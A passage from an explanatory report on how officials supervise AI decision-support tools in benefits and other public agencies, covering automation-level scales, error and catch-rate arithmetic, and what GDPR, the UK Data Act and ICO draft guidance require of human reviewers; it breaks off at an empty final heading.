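# Automation levels and human supervision of AI decision support in public administration

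## What AI decision support does in public agencies and why a person supervises it

AI decision support in public administration is software that selects, summarises, scores or recommends while an official formally makes the decision. Agencies use it in decisions about benefits, asylum, child protection and bail. The reviewer is the official who sees the system's output and can accept or change it before it takes effect. Most agencies promise to have a reviewer. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) assured members of Congress at a July 2026 hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives benefit claimants much the same assurance.

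Some of this software learns from past cases, and some follows rules that programmers wrote. A reviewer's job is similar with either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection within the EU's own institutions, also covers both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

### One claim on its way through an agency

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker applies to her city for help with the rent after her employer cut her hours in March. The income register the city consults still shows her old, higher wage.

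Software first sorts the day's applications by their likelihood of fraud or error. Applications that score above a threshold, for example because the form and the register disagree, go to a caseworker, while most others go straight to payment. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model like this since May 2022 for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the procedure. DWP pauses payment on a high-scoring request until a caseworker has reviewed it. It removes the score and mixes in a control group so that the caseworker does not know whether the model sent the case. DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample, but also found that it over-refers older claimants and people who are not UK nationals.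 Caseworkers eventually approve the legitimate requests, with a median delay of one day, but they cannot undo the work those claimants have already done to find and send extra evidence. Caseworkers reviewing referrals also do not see the wrong claims that scored low.

DWP is now testing another model, to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review. In November 2026 the department told reporters that staff will make every decision on the selected cases, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says 21 per cent of the reviews find a payment error, so being selected is a weak sign that anything is wrong.

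The city caseworker's file contains payslips, a tenancy agreement and some letters, which a language model has condensed to one page. The page gives the wage from the register but leaves out the employer's letter about the shorter hours. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, explains why an omission is harder to catch than a false statement. A reader can check a false statement against the record, but nothing in the output points to what is missing, so the reader can find it only by redoing the work. A similar problem arose with American veterans' claims for high blood pressure. A VA tool extracted blood-pressure readings and medication data from treatment records and put them on a summary sheet for staff. When the department's inspector general (VA OIG) examined the project in 2023, the sheets lacked comprehensive readings, and 16 of the claims reviewed, or 27 percent,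 had inaccurate decisions. The sample was small, but the result is still concerning.

The city's software then scores the urgency of the claimant's need, and the score is low because the software uses the old wage. Scores can also help people. A DWP model flags child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*.

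The last kind of support is a recommendation, such as a drafted refusal with reasons, which the caseworker signs or rejects. In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was about to introduce this for unemployment benefit appeals. A Google tool reviews the hearing material and the relevant law and drafts a ruling in five minutes, and the referee who held the hearing must approve it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the process takes anywhere from ten minutes to several hours without the tool, and that the human check takes ten to thirty minutes with it. Checking the draft for an easy appeal can therefore take as long as the old process did. The time savings come from hard appeals, where a referee would also need the longest to find a mistake.

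One out-of-date record has now affected all four kinds of support, and only the caseworker is in a position to notice. Unless he opens the employer's letter instead of trusting the page, the city will refuse to pay an eligible claimant. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for Avola, a Dutch benefits tool. The public register of algorithms describes Avola as support for a caseworker who makes the final decision, but that safeguard fails if the caseworker misses the out-of-date data.

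### Reasons for keeping an official there

People supervise AI decision support because it makes mistakes that they may be able to correct. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main objective of human oversight, and in some cases oversight plainly does this. A participant interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the UK public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a care assessment and found, on reading the summary, that it described something completely different. The participant said the client might not have got the right care plan if the social worker had not read it. This is a second-hand account of one summary, and the social worker presumably knew the case, which many reviewers do not. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing,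 argues that to spot an error in a general-purpose AI tool's analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or derive it independently. That uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

Officials also judge individual circumstances, and software that follows its rules perfectly can still get these judgments wrong. A 2022 change in Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's payments after a missed obligation, but nobody coded that step into the computer system. It kept cancelling payments automatically, without officials exercising that discretion. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, the error went undetected from April 2022 until September 2023, and the responsible department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints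 about federal agencies, reported all this in 2025.

Consistency is a real argument against letting assessors override an algorithm, because people with the same needs should get the same money and assessors disagree with one another. Australia acted on that argument in its home-care programme for older people, where an algorithm turns an assessor's answers into one of eight funding levels and the government removed the assessor's power to override it. A single level can be worth 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found the system unreasonable because assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) adds that the government expects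 to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The Ombudsman wants the law changed so that assessors can override mistakes, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Until then, assessors collect the data but do not review the result in any useful sense.

Accountability is another reason for human supervision. A citizen who receives a refusal should be able to find out who made the decision, ask that person for reasons and contest them. Participants in *Fault Lines* wanted a human in the process largely for this reason, and several bodies of law set conditions on what the human must do.

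An agency can easily give claimants a person to complain to without having that person correct errors, as when a caseworker signs two hundred drafts a day without opening a file. Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to this between 2016 and 2019. Software matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Poland's employment service had a milder version of the problem. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

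The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person in that position a "moral crumple zone" because the official takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a harsher charge, that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. This goes too far as a judgment of all human review, since some reviewers do catch mistakes, but it seems right as a warning about promises of review. The VA can truthfully say that an employee decides every claim even if staff cuts leave examiners less time for each file. At the July hearing, a member of Congress complained that the agency had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025.

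### In the loop, on the loop, and how attention slips

The city's caseworker is a human in the loop because the caseworker must act before each decision takes effect. If the city let the letters go out automatically while a supervisor watched and could step in, the supervisor would be a human on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the first arrangement as stronger but slower, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. The second arrangement is faster but relies on the supervisor's vigilance, which fades. Engineers also grade such arrangements on a finer, ten-level scale.

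Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe two ways supervision fails. Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. The caseworker shows it if he signs the refusal without reading the employer's letter in the file. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, as he would if he stopped opening files after a month of good drafts. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that formal authority does not protect against either. Experiments have measured how often people follow wrong advice. Vigilance declines when errors are rare, so improving a system can lead people to review it less carefully.

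### Counting the errors that remain

An agency can put all this into four rates. The error rate, *e*, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Reviewers make mistakes of their own, so there is also a false override rate, *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The remaining error rate is the share of decisions still wrong after review:

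remaining error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers the wrong outputs that slip through. The second covers the correct ones that the reviewer spoils.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases with *e* = 5%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%. It makes 500 errors, of which the reviewer corrects 300 and misses 200. The reviewer also wrongly changes 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs. That leaves 390 wrong decisions, or 3.9% of cases. Review has therefore reduced the number of wrong decisions by only 22%, even though the reviewer caught 60% of the system's errors.

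The result depends heavily on how good the system was before review. Nevada's contract required the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, which allows an error rate of 10%. In the table, the reviewer stays the same and only the system changes.

| Error rate of the system | Wrong before review | Corrected | Missed | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
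| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 580 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 198 | 238 |

In the last row, review more than doubles the number of wrong decisions. Review lowers the total only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. With a 5% error rate and a 2% false override rate, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the errors for review to improve accuracy.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not help. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the reviewer's task with signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell a signal from noise (sensitivity) from how ready the observer is to report one (response bias). A reviewer who becomes readier to object, but no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, will change more of both. In the 5% example, raising the catch rate by one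 percentage point corrects 5 more wrong decisions, while raising the false override rate by one percentage point spoils 95 more correct ones.

The override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, is also inconclusive because it does not show how many of the changes were mistakes. Here the rate is 4.9%, or 490 changes, of which 190 were mistakes.

The formula assumes that when a reviewer overrides a wrong output, the new decision is right. That is always true for a yes-or-no decision, but when the decision is an amount of money or one of eight funding levels, the reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food-benefit programme, therefore treats spotting an error and fixing it as separate steps. When the simulated reviewers' success at fixing flagged errors fell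 from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met the target through AI-only review fell from 21 to 17. In the example of 10,000 cases, if only 80% of the 300 justified overrides led to the right decision, 60 more people would receive a wrong decision, bringing the total to 450.

These rates also depend on what the agency counts as an error. The VA automated about 8,100 decisions on death benefits for veterans' survivors, using predefined rules and no language model. VA OIG (2026) found that the evidence supported granting the benefit in most of them, but that at least 8,000 of the decisions or the letters announcing them had a legal or procedural deficiency, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2% of the decisions had legal errors, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. The error rate was therefore at least 2% or nearly 99%, depending on whether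 a defective letter counts. An agency has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

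## Describing which parts of a decision the system performs

Each catch rate applies to one kind of output. In the housing claim, the city's software produced four outputs before the caseworker signed anything: a place in the queue, a summary, a score and a draft letter. Each can be wrong independently of the others, and the caseworker may never see some of them. Anyone setting up a review therefore first needs a list of the outputs that notes how much of the decision each one leaves to the official. Engineers have written such descriptions since the 1970s, at first for remote-controlled machines.

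### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Later authors usually give its ten levels in roughly this form:

1. The human does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
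4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its programming calls for that.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

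A caseworker who signs refusals drafted by the software works at level 4 if he sends the letter himself, and at level 5 if his signature makes the software send it. In both cases he is a human in the loop. At level 6 he would be on the loop, because the software would send the letter unless he vetoed it within a set time.

A single number doesn't show which parts of a decision the system performs, though. The caseworker stays at level 4 whether he reads the whole file or only the one-page summary, which omits the employer's letter. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be high on one and low on the next. For instance, the UK Home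 Office's tool for summarising asylum interviews automates analysis and leaves the choice to the official.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate. They propose judging a design mainly by how people perform with it, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Researchers often combine stage and level into a single ordering, the degree of automation, which is higher when a system automates a later stage or operates at a higher level. A meta-analysis has tested how well the degree of automation predicts people's performance.

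### How traceable and predictable the software is

Two systems can do the same share of the work but be very different to supervise. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, give the example of two self-driving cars. Both drive without help, but one always responds to the same information in the same way, while the other learns from experience and exchanges data with other systems. Their taxonomy therefore has two axes. They wrote it for managers and lawyers without technical training.

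The automation axis has five levels: the system offers options, acts after approval, acts unless someone vetoes, acts and then informs someone, or acts without informing anyone. These levels largely overlap with the ten-level scale. The other axis, technical autonomy, is how independently the software works on a given task. Four yes-or-no questions determine a system's position on this axis.

| Level of autonomy | Can an observer trace how it gets from input to output? | Does the same input always give the same output? | Does it learn from experience? | Can it widen its own inputs? |
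|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deterministic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Non-transparent | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Indetermined | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Adaptable | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Open | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A simple calculator belongs at level 1. A program that weighs many factors in a way the user cannot follow belongs at level 2, and one with a deliberate element of chance belongs at level 3. Simmler and Frischknecht put machine learning at level 4, or at level 5 if it also draws new data from the internet.

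This ladder works only if systems acquire the four properties in that order, and many current systems don't. For example, an agency might use a language model that it doesn't retrain but that can fetch documents from other databases. The model's answers vary and it can widen its inputs, but it doesn't learn from the cases it handles, so no row fits it. A risk model that nobody retrains gives the same claim the same score every time, so it counts as level 2 under the questions, even though it uses machine learning. Simmler and Frischknecht accept that yes-or-no answers are a simplification.

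An agency can skip the total and keep the four answers, because each affects the review. If nobody can trace the reasoning, the reviewer can check only the result. If the same input can give different outputs, one successful test of a case proves little. If the system widens its own inputs, it is hard for the reviewer to know what the system looked at. If the system learns, any test stays valid for only a limited time. DWP already has this last problem with its model for Universal Credit advances, because it feeds the results of caseworkers' reviews back into the algorithm. The National Audit Office points out that DWP therefore has to keep updating its assessment of whether the model is fair.

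In *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, Van Rooy (2024) applies the five automation levels to government and asks which errors of human judgment are likely at each. At the lowest level, he imagines software that offers a city three uses for a site: a park, a commercial centre or housing. A policymaker might favour whichever option comes first, the one that fits an existing belief, or the park because she recently attended a successful park opening. He proposes offering a diverse set of options and explaining how each serves the city's goals. These are plausible guesses based on general psychology, and he did not test them on officials.

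The example also shows that the automation axis leaves out software that summarises a file or picks which file to open, because even at the axis's lowest level the system offers a decision. Public agencies use a great deal of both kinds of software, so the four stages are a better framework for them, with the autonomy questions as a supplement.

### A procedure for coding a system

To code a system, the coder follows one case from before anyone in the agency has looked at it until after the decision letter has gone out, and records every step at which software changes what an official sees or decides. Some of these steps are easy to forget, such as a website self-check that discourages people from applying, the ordering of the queue, or an automatic deadline.

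When a process branches, each branch needs its own line in the description, because a single automation level would be wrong for some cases. Amsterdam, for example, has an online form for self-employed people who seek income support. According to *Application form Bbz*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, the form's decision tree either awards the benefit automatically or passes the application to an employee, depending on the applicant's answers.

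The next task is to identify the step's stage, which depends on what the step produces. Adding documents or data to the file is gathering. Producing a score, a summary or a finding is analysis. Deciding what should happen to the case is choosing, and sending a letter or stopping a payment is carrying out. A score with a threshold counts as two steps, because calculating the score is analysis and sending every case above the threshold to a caseworker is choosing.

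The level then depends on what the official can still see, and on what happens if the official does nothing. Ten levels are more than most agencies can use consistently, and most of the ten describe choosing and acting anyway. Three are enough:

| Stage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Finds what the official asks for | Collects material that the official can check and add to | Determines what enters the file |
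| Analysing | Sorts or highlights the record | Gives a finding together with its grounds | Gives a score or summary that replaces the record |
| Choosing | Offers several options | Recommends one option | Makes a choice that stands unless someone steps in |
| Carrying out | Prepares a letter or payment | Acts after approval | Acts without approval |

Finally, the coder names the official, if any, who sees the result of the step and can change it before the next step begins. It helps to have two people code the system separately. If they disagree, it may be because nobody in the agency knows exactly what the software does.

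The table below applies this to three systems. The first is the model that DWP is testing for its Universal Credit reviews. It is coded on the assumption that it will replace the simpler rules DWP now uses for automatic selection. The second is Avola, the benefits tool that Rotterdam has used since June 2022. The third is an invented AI agent that requests documents from applicants and drafts refusals for the city where the warehouse worker applied for help with her rent.

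| System | Step | Stage | Level | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWP selection model | Scores existing claims | Analysing | High | Nobody |
| | Selects claims for review | Choosing | High | Review agent, who can drop a claim that is out of scope |
| | Requests evidence and interviews the claimant | Gathering | None: a person does it | Review agent |
| | Decides whether to change the payment | Choosing | None: a person does it | DWP official |
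| Avola | Tells residents whether they may qualify, before they apply | Analysing | High | Nobody |
| | Takes in the applicant's data | Gathering | Medium | Caseworker |
| | Applies the benefit rules and names the decisive data | Analysing | Medium | Caseworker |
| | Advises for or against the benefit | Choosing | Medium | Caseworker |
| Invented agent | Chooses which documents to request | Choosing | High | Nobody |
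| | Sends the request, with a deadline | Carrying out | High | Nobody |
| | Condenses the replies to one page | Analysing | High | Caseworker, if he opens the file |
| | Drafts a refusal | Choosing | Medium | Caseworker |
| | Sends the letter once he has signed | Carrying out | Medium | Caseworker |

### When "a human decides" is true only of the last step

DWP's assurance that staff make every decision on a selected claim is true of the last DWP row in the table. Staff also do substantial work before that decision. In what DWP calls a Targeted Case Review, a review agent looks over the claim, requests and studies evidence, and interviews the claimant by telephone. The National Audit Office found that agents completed an average of 1.07 cases a day in 2024–25.

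Even so, software has already selected the claim for review by the time the agent starts. Selected claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. Agents can send reminders, and can pause a review when a claimant is in hospital. Most reviewed claims turn out to be correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process, though the sample is too small to show how common any one experience is. Claimants also have little chance to contest their selection, because DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, according to IBTimes UK.

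The assurance also does not specify which human decides. By January 2025 the outsourcing company TP had around 2,600 full-time-equivalent agents doing these reviews. They have no authority to decide on entitlement, so they pass any case that needs such a decision to DWP staff. In those cases the official who decides is not the person who interviewed the claimant.

Selection also limits how many errors even an excellent reviewer can correct. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 claims are wrong, and that a model sends 1,000 claims to reviewers, picking wrong ones at three times the rate of random selection. Then 600 of the 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers with a catch rate of 60% correct 360 of them, or 18% of all the wrong claims. Perfect reviewers would correct 30%. If *s* is the share of wrong claims sent to reviewers and *d* is the reviewers' catch rate, review corrects a share *sd* of all the wrong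 claims, and training reviewers does not raise *s*.

An agency can learn about the claims a model doesn't select only by reviewing some of them. DWP adds randomly chosen cases to its reviews to check for new types of error. In a separate random sample, which DWP uses for its annual statistics, 24% of claims were incorrect, compared with 20% in the targeted reviews. DWP attributes the difference to the statistics including any error of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews are meant to find larger ones. That may well be right, but it means that comparing the two figures can't show whether targeting works better than random selection.

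The same question arises with a tool that selects people for a benefit. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, Amsterdam uses software to pick out qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, and the handler always makes the final decision. Whoever classifies this tool has to find out whether the handler also opens the requests that the software did not pick. If not, the handler can refuse relief to someone who should not get it, but cannot grant it to someone the software wrongly left out.

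Avola looks much better on this test. For each application, it produces a report with its advice, how it applied the law, and the data that determined the result. The caseworker can depart from the advice. *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, Rotterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, gives this description and adds that only incorrect information can lead to incorrect advice, because the city checks the rules systematically. That seems too confident, since the same entry calls the rules an interpretation of the Dutch benefits law, and an interpretation can be mistaken. The Australian system that kept cancelling job seekers' payments was missing a step that the law required.

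The first row is the weakest part of Avola's coding. Rotterdam also offers residents an advice module, which replaces a consultant they could ask about their chances. If the module wrongly discourages someone from applying, there will be no file in which a caseworker could notice the error.

The coding also leaves out the extra work a caseworker must do to disagree with the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes an unnamed Dutch city where caseworkers have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff check, only when they depart from the advice of Avola, the system the city uses. The city did not track Avola's errors. In its human-rights assessment, it wrote that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

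Even a diligent caseworker can miss an error made by the invented agent. Suppose the agent asks the warehouse worker for her last three payslips and her tenancy agreement, but not for proof that her employer cut her hours permanently. The payslips she sends include some weeks at the old hours, so the agent calculates an average income that is too high and drafts a refusal. The caseworker reads the whole file and finds that the refusal follows from the evidence. The mistake was in the document request, which the agent sent weeks earlier without his approval. To catch it, he would have to ask what else the file should contain, and nothing on his screen prompts him to do that. An official should therefore approve the list of documents before the agent sends it, or at least see the list next to the draft.

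### The dispute over whether levels are useful

Human-factors researchers disagree about whether levels should be used in design at all. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and robots work together, object that levels treat work as a quantity to divide between human and machine, when the result depends mostly on how the two rely on each other. They would list, for each task, who can do it, who can help, and what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other. For the invented agent, "medium" is a correct label for the drafting step, but it doesn't show that the caseworker depends on the agent's earlier choice of documents. The column that lists who can change each result only partly meets the objection, because it treats the steps one at a time.

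Another objection is that levels predict poorly. David Kaber, who helped develop one of the standard scales, acknowledges that experiments on levels have given inconsistent results and that many of them used artificial tasks. He would still keep and refine the framework, because it is convenient and designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, reply that after 65 years of imprecise predictions the concept itself is probably at fault, and that adding detail won't fix it.

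Jamieson and Skraaning draw their evidence from studies of people at skilled work. Only four of the 18 studies in the main meta-analysis used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compare those four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. For each study, they give a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and routine performance. It was 1 for airline pilots, −0.82 for a group of military personnel doing a task outside their expertise, and zero in the other three studies, including their own. The nuclear operators' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, whereas designers usually worry that it will decline.

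Five studies with such different tasks can't settle much. A zero here means that a study found no statistically significant ordering, and a small study can easily miss a real one. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis. They also accept that levels may predict well for simple work. Their table does show that nobody can yet predict from the level alone how well experienced staff will perform. None of the five studies included caseworkers, and it isn't obvious whether checking a drafted refusal is more like a student's laboratory task or running a reactor.

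Some industries tried levels and gave them up. Several airlines based policies on a strict hierarchy of cockpit automation, but dropped it after finding that pilots switch functions on and off independently, in combinations that can't be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody did. In support of levels, Kaber cites the car industry, which has adopted a standard set of driving levels. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that this standard excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in the driving.

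Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the model he had proposed with Parasuraman and Sheridan. Its central claim is that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. Wickens argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. This trade-off is a trend across many systems, so an agency can't use it alone to work out how many errors its own caseworkers will miss.

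Rating each stage separately answers the airlines' complaint, since it no longer forces a mixed system onto a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate this approach and warn that it leads to descriptions of unique cases instead of general predictions. Losing general predictions matters to someone designing a new cockpit, but it matters much less to a public agency, because the agency lacks a description of its own case.

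An agency that uses the coding this way can see which steps involve no official and can identify an update that moves a step from medium to high as a change that needs a new review. It can also spot a misleading assurance, such as "an employee decides" when that applies to only one row out of five. The coding does not provide the error rate or the catch rate. It also does not establish whether software should do the task at all, a question that Simmler and Frischknecht expressly leave outside their taxonomy.

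Systems can also get identical labels even when people review their advice very differently. The Leiden region has used Avola since August 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Assess assistance application*. The region describes it in almost the same words as Rotterdam, but adds that an employee always checks the advice. The application steps would get the same codes in both places. But if a caseworker in one has an hour for each file and a caseworker in the other has ten minutes, they will not catch the same errors.

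## Establishing what the law requires of the reviewer

European data protection law has special rules for decisions made without real human involvement, and a reviewer's signature alone does not avoid them. Whether a caseworker has ten minutes or an hour for a file may therefore affect whether those rules apply. The EU's AI Act lists what a reviewer must be able to do, and a benefits tool in an EU country may come under both laws. Canada and the United States sort systems by their possible effects on people, and the category determines the agency's duties.

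### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone housing support has a legal effect. A solely automated decision with such effects is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

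Agencies usually need a law that authorises automated decisions, because a benefit isn't a contract and someone who can't pay the rent can hardly consent freely. The Netherlands has a law that allows automated decisions when they are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, provided they aren't based on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Amsterdam's decision tree for self-employed people would probably qualify, but a fraud score would not.

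If an official is genuinely involved in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. Agencies therefore have a reason to call their software "decision support", but a ruling by the EU Court of Justice limits how far that label protects them. The ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a loan applicant a poor score. A bank refused the loan, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed only its general method and argued that the bank had made the decision.

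In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If SCHUFA had been right, only the bank would have owed the applicant an explanation, even though only SCHUFA could give one. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

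For a public agency, this means that the steps before the signature matter legally. If the city buys its urgency score from a company and its caseworkers nearly always follow that score, the score itself may count as the decision. The ruling's reach is less clear when one agency both calculates the score and decides the case, since that agency can explain both.

Frequent agreement with the software doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, either. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the reviewer accepted 95% of outputs and still caught 60% of the errors. To know whether its caseworkers are really involved, the agency has to find out what they looked at before agreeing.

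Article 22 may soon change, but in early December 2026 it still has its original wording. The European Commission proposed a rewrite in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. In March, the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomed a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, that appeared to drop the changes (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). By May, the Council's draft had restored most of the rewrite but kept the "right not to be subject", according to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The May draft moved that point to an explanatory recital, a change that matters more to lenders than to benefits agencies.

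The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October. Talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced the UK version of the article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Such decisions are generally lawful if the agency tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft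 Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

The restrictions remain strict for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An agency can automate such decisions only with explicit consent, or with both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract. Decisions about disability benefits would usually fall under this rule.

A British agency whose reviewers merely sign is therefore not necessarily breaking the law by automating. But it may mistake the signatures for meaningful involvement and so never set up the safeguards. Ministers can also decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a particular arrangement does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

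The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The restrictions do not apply to their decisions if the process includes an "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision. A process would pass that test even if the person signed two hundred drafts a day without reading them.

### The British regulator's tests

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) sets out draft criteria for everyone else (ADM is automated decision-making). Under these criteria, the reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and needs the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The agency should record how the reviewer was involved.

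These criteria apply to every decision before it takes effect. Ad hoc spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The draft therefore rules out most human-on-the-loop arrangements as a way of avoiding the rules on automated decisions.

It can also cover decisions in the claimant's favour. In the hypothetical city, applications with a low fraud score go straight to payment. The ICO's draft counts both approving and refusing a benefit as legal effects, so those payments look like automated decisions. Few of the people paid will complain, but the city would still owe them the safeguards.

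The ICO makes an exception for software that applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a business's list of accepted payment cards. A fraud score is different because it evaluates personal information. A rule-based benefits tool is harder to classify, since its programmers may have had to interpret a complicated law.

The ICO's work on recruitment shows how it would apply the tests. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO engaged with believed their scoring tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were often making them. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely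 automated, even though a person clicked the button and the green candidates had a proper review.

An agency can look for the same pattern among its own caseworkers by comparing how long they spend on cases where the software made different recommendations. The average time across all cases won't reveal the pattern, because long reviews of some can hide two-second glances at others.

The tests are still in draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had said it would publish final guidance in the summer, according to Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes its AI and automated-decision guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. An agency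 setting up a review now has to work from the draft and be ready to change the review's design.

An agency still has duties after it passes the tests. Decisions outside the automated-decision rules often still need human review under wider data protection law or public-sector rules, according to LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities. The agency must make that review timely and competent as well as show that a person was involved.

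### What the reviewer must be able to do

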